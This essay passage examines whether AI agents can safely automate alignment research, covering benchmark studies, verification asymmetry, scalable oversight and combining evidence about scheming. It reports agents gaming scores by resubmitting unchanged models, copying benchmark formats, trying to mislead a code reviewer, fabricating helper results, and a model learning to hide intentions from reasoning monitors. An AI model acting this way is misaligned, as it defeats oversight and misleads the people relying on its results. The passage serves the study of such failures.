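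When a problem has a score, agents may not even need people to suggest where to start. Thirty runs that began with a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed human researchers on another scored problem, which was to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

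### Side effects and cheating

Training that makes a model more honest could also make it less useful. Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. They rejected a method if the 95 per cent confidence interval for any of these scores lay entirely below the original model's. This check can miss a small loss in these abilities, and it does not cover others. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

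To prevent cheating, a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read each method's code before it ran and rejected any that used benchmark data. After the runs, a monitor searched the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones, confirming cheating in 39 (2.4 per cent). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents either built training data that copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 attempts became a reported method.

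The true rate may be higher, because the agents and their judge were the same model and may have shared blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

The agents also had to describe each method in a short paper before they saw its result, so that a person could understand what they had tried. Many of the methods were familiar. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on published work. A specialist could probably follow one of these papers quickly, but a method could rank first without anyone having understood it. There were 1,601 papers, and the methods grew more complex during each run, according to ratings by Claude Sonnet 5.

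*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a version of the study on Anthropic's blog, describes fixes as being judged by an objective benchmark rather than a fallible human. The paper is more cautious, referring to benchmarks chosen in advance and limiting its title to well-characterized failures. This caution is justified because whoever wrote the benchmark had to decide what counts as deception. In two further runs, agents had to propose more unusual methods. These did at least as well as the usual methods on the benchmarks, but in Petri's conversations the one for power seeking did much better than the usual method and the one for sycophancy did worse.

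### Two research questions without a score

The same model did much worse when it had no number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the tables of data a model receives no longer resemble those it was built for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and time on graphics processors to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. One of the original paper's authors then graded the result.

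Both authors rejected the agents' papers, giving the first 2 points out of 6 and the second 1. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments with very little help, but their conclusions did not follow from their evidence. The agent working on personas had studied only a few traits, which seemed hand-picked. The other had tried six statistics taken from a model's internals, found that none helped, and concluded that the internals offered no usable signal. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

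Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors', but dropped them after small experiments. The first agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The second ruled out all its ideas within 14 hours and never looked for a new one, although it had about 110 hours left. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Each agent used less than half its budget for model usage. When Kirgis and colleagues gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol, it made many of the same mistakes, though it used up its budget in just over two days.

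Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some members of the team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report failure, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. Chen's agents had advantages besides a score, since they shared their results and each experiment took only half an hour.

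Reassuringly, the final papers in the study did not hide or misrepresent results. Helper agents had invented or misreported results in five cases, but the agent in charge caught each one before the final draft. The graders also easily recognised bad work, which matters because a flawed AI safety paper would be much more dangerous if experts accepted it.

### Judging the work and judging its maker

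Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the finished work, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. In his example, a reader can judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate by working through its claims or by finding out who wrote and reviewed it. Most judgements combine the two. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent and partly because he doubts that the suspect could invent it, so the same alibi from a far cleverer suspect would be weaker evidence.

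Carlsmith thinks output-focused evaluation works best when there is a number to improve, and fairly well in what he calls normal science, such as physics and biology, where experiments and mathematics expose many mistakes. He counts most empirical alignment research as normal science and is fairly optimistic about automating it. He worries more about conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include theories of what an agent is, accounts of how AI could become dangerous, and some of the arguments that a whole system is safe. Alignment researchers already disagree about which human work of this kind is any good.

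Process-focused evaluation may help where people cannot judge the output. Suppose people can grade physics problems of difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train an AI on level 1 and see whether it also does well on level 2, which gives them some evidence about level 3. This fails if the AI is scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own), because it could do well on levels 1 and 2 to be trusted with level 3. Carlsmith therefore thinks detecting and preventing scheming is especially important, and hopes tools for examining a model's internal activity will help.

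His strategy is to automate empirical research first and use much of it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. The agents would only have to match the best human experts.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute are less optimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, even about agents that aren't scheming. They point out that apparently routine empirical work requires many judgement calls. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide what to look for, how to interpret a conversation and what to report. Agents may also make mistakes that human reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal the test to the model.

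### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the optimism about automated alignment research depends on the idea that people can recognise good work they could not have produced. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, including alignment research. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday examples. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check the solution. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but a visitor can quickly see whether it works.

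The Sudoku fully supports the claim, because the rules of the puzzle cover everything that matters. The website supports it only in part, because some of its properties are easy to check and others are not. A visitor can see that her photographs load but not that an attacker could read her messages, as with the function for downloading invoices.

John Wentworth argued in 2022 that checking a solution is not generally easier than producing one. He suggested that people get the opposite impression from thinking about problems like Sudoku, which belong to a class that computer scientists define by how easy the answers are to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. This is easy, since the program can just print a word and end. But no method can decide for every program whether it will stop, so someone who must check any program they are given may have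 a harder task than the programmer.

Wentworth's example is correct, but a customer does not have to judge every possible program. She can reject an obscure one and ask for another that is easier to follow or comes with a proof. This works as long as bad programs look doubtful. If a contractor delivers a large program with a well-hidden security hole, the customer sees no reason to reject it. The contractor could have avoided the hole by using only methods he understood well, whereas the customer has to look for every kind of mistake he might have made.

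Safety research written by an AI agent is harder to evaluate when the agent learns from a reviewer's verdicts. In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one reader objects that choosing strategies that look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer, much as Sakana's search rewarded kernels that exploited its tests. Another reader replies that nobody knows how large this problem is for alignment research.

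Supporters of Leike's view can also point out that if people cannot recognise a good safety method, they could not recognise one from a human colleague either. Using Carlsmith's distinction, one can answer that people usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to solve the problem and not just win approval, so they can rely partly on the process. They may have no such evidence about an AI.

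Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, claimed in 2022 that no plan from an AI is both powerful enough to matter and safe for people to check. The claim seems to depend on two premises, that such a plan must rely on knowledge people lack and that people cannot foresee the effects of a plan that does. Chess illustrates the second premise, since a beginner can see that a champion's move is legal but not that it wins.

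AlphaEvolve's multiplication method shows that people can fully check some things they had failed to find. But its 4,096 equations cover everything the method has to do, while a plan for acting in the world can have effects that nobody thought to list. The first premise is also uncertain. Carlsmith's strategy requires only work at the level of the best human experts, though he accepts that even unlimited work at that level might not be enough. Neither example shows whether there is a powerful plan that people can check.

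### What the producer knows

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, described a related difficulty he called informed oversight. To judge a piece of work, an overseer has to know whatever its producer knows about it. One of Chen's agents, for example, planned to put false beliefs into its training questions and knew that a forbidden benchmark did exactly this. It reasoned that it could defend the plan as a general technique if it varied the wording enough. A reviewer who saw only the varied wording would have had little reason to object.

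The later monitor had an advantage over such a reviewer because it could read the agent's reasoning. This helps only if agents keep writing down their real reasons. Carlsmith cites a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues trained a model not to express bad intentions in its reasoning. The model learned to hide its intentions but kept exploiting its tests.

Human judges can also become less accurate when a model is trained on their approval. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and other researchers found that this training made a language model's wrong answers more convincing. The problem can be hard to notice. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and that people approve 90 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, or 60 per cent of all answers. After training, half the answers are still right, but people now approve 50 per cent of the wrong ones because they are more persuasive.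 The overall approval rate rises to 70 per cent, so the model appears to have improved, but the share of approved answers that are wrong has risen from 25 to 36 per cent.

Bowkis and colleagues expect that if agents doing safety research learn from the approval of human reviewers, the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss.

### AI help for the judges

Other AI systems might help people judge the work better, an approach called scalable oversight. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them, which may let the person judge one crucial point instead of the whole work. In decomposition, an AI splits a hard question into smaller ones that people can answer, which helps only if the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original. Leike repeats his claim in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that evaluation is easier than generation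 in alignment research, but says that nobody really knows how well the proposed methods work.

The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, including that the traits were hand-picked. But they listed serious faults beside trivial ones and mostly recommended a weak rejection, while the experts were far more negative. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that both papers were bad, so the study cannot show whether AI reviewers can tell good research from bad.

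Carlsmith doubts that debate or decomposition would let a large team of untrained crowd workers judge new research in string theory. Experts might face the same problem with work far beyond their own. Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the smaller questions produced by decomposition will still be matters of judgement. An expert can confirm a false step that OSVerify points to in a mathematical paper, but two experts may disagree with each other about an AI reviewer's objection that an experiment on a small model is irrelevant to a much larger one.

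People can test some of these methods now. Carlsmith suggests withholding recent results in string theory from an AI's training data and seeing whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with its help. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team uses AI to look for them. The second team's success rate would apply only to the kinds of error the first team planted.

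### Combining the evidence

Even if every paper is sound, somebody has to combine many results to judge whether a new system is safe enough to use. Bowkis and colleagues think this step could go badly wrong. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming but all depend on the same theory of how models behave.

Suppose that researchers start with even odds that the model is scheming, and that each favourable result is twice as likely if it is not. If the ten results are independent, the odds against scheming become

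2^10 to 1 = 1,024 to 1

or a chance of scheming below 0.1 per cent. If all ten stand or fall with the shared theory, they count as only one result. The odds are then 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming is one in three. No reader of a single paper could discover this difference, because it depends on how the papers are related.

Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so they are more likely than human researchers to make the same mistakes, though papers by human researchers also share assumptions. Agents can also produce far more papers, which makes hidden connections harder to find. An AI could select a few key papers for people to read, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that people would then have to trust its selection. In most sciences, later experiments correct a mistaken consensus, but people might not discover a mistake about the safety of a powerful AI until they were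 already using it.

*Automation collapse* describes two ways people could become confident in an AI that other AI systems had trained. They could study afterwards what those systems did and work out why the result is safe. Or they could have good reason to trust the whole arrangement, including the agents that did the research and the method that judged it. But the second way requires people to already have a design for a highly capable and safe AI system, which is much of what they had hoped the agents would find.
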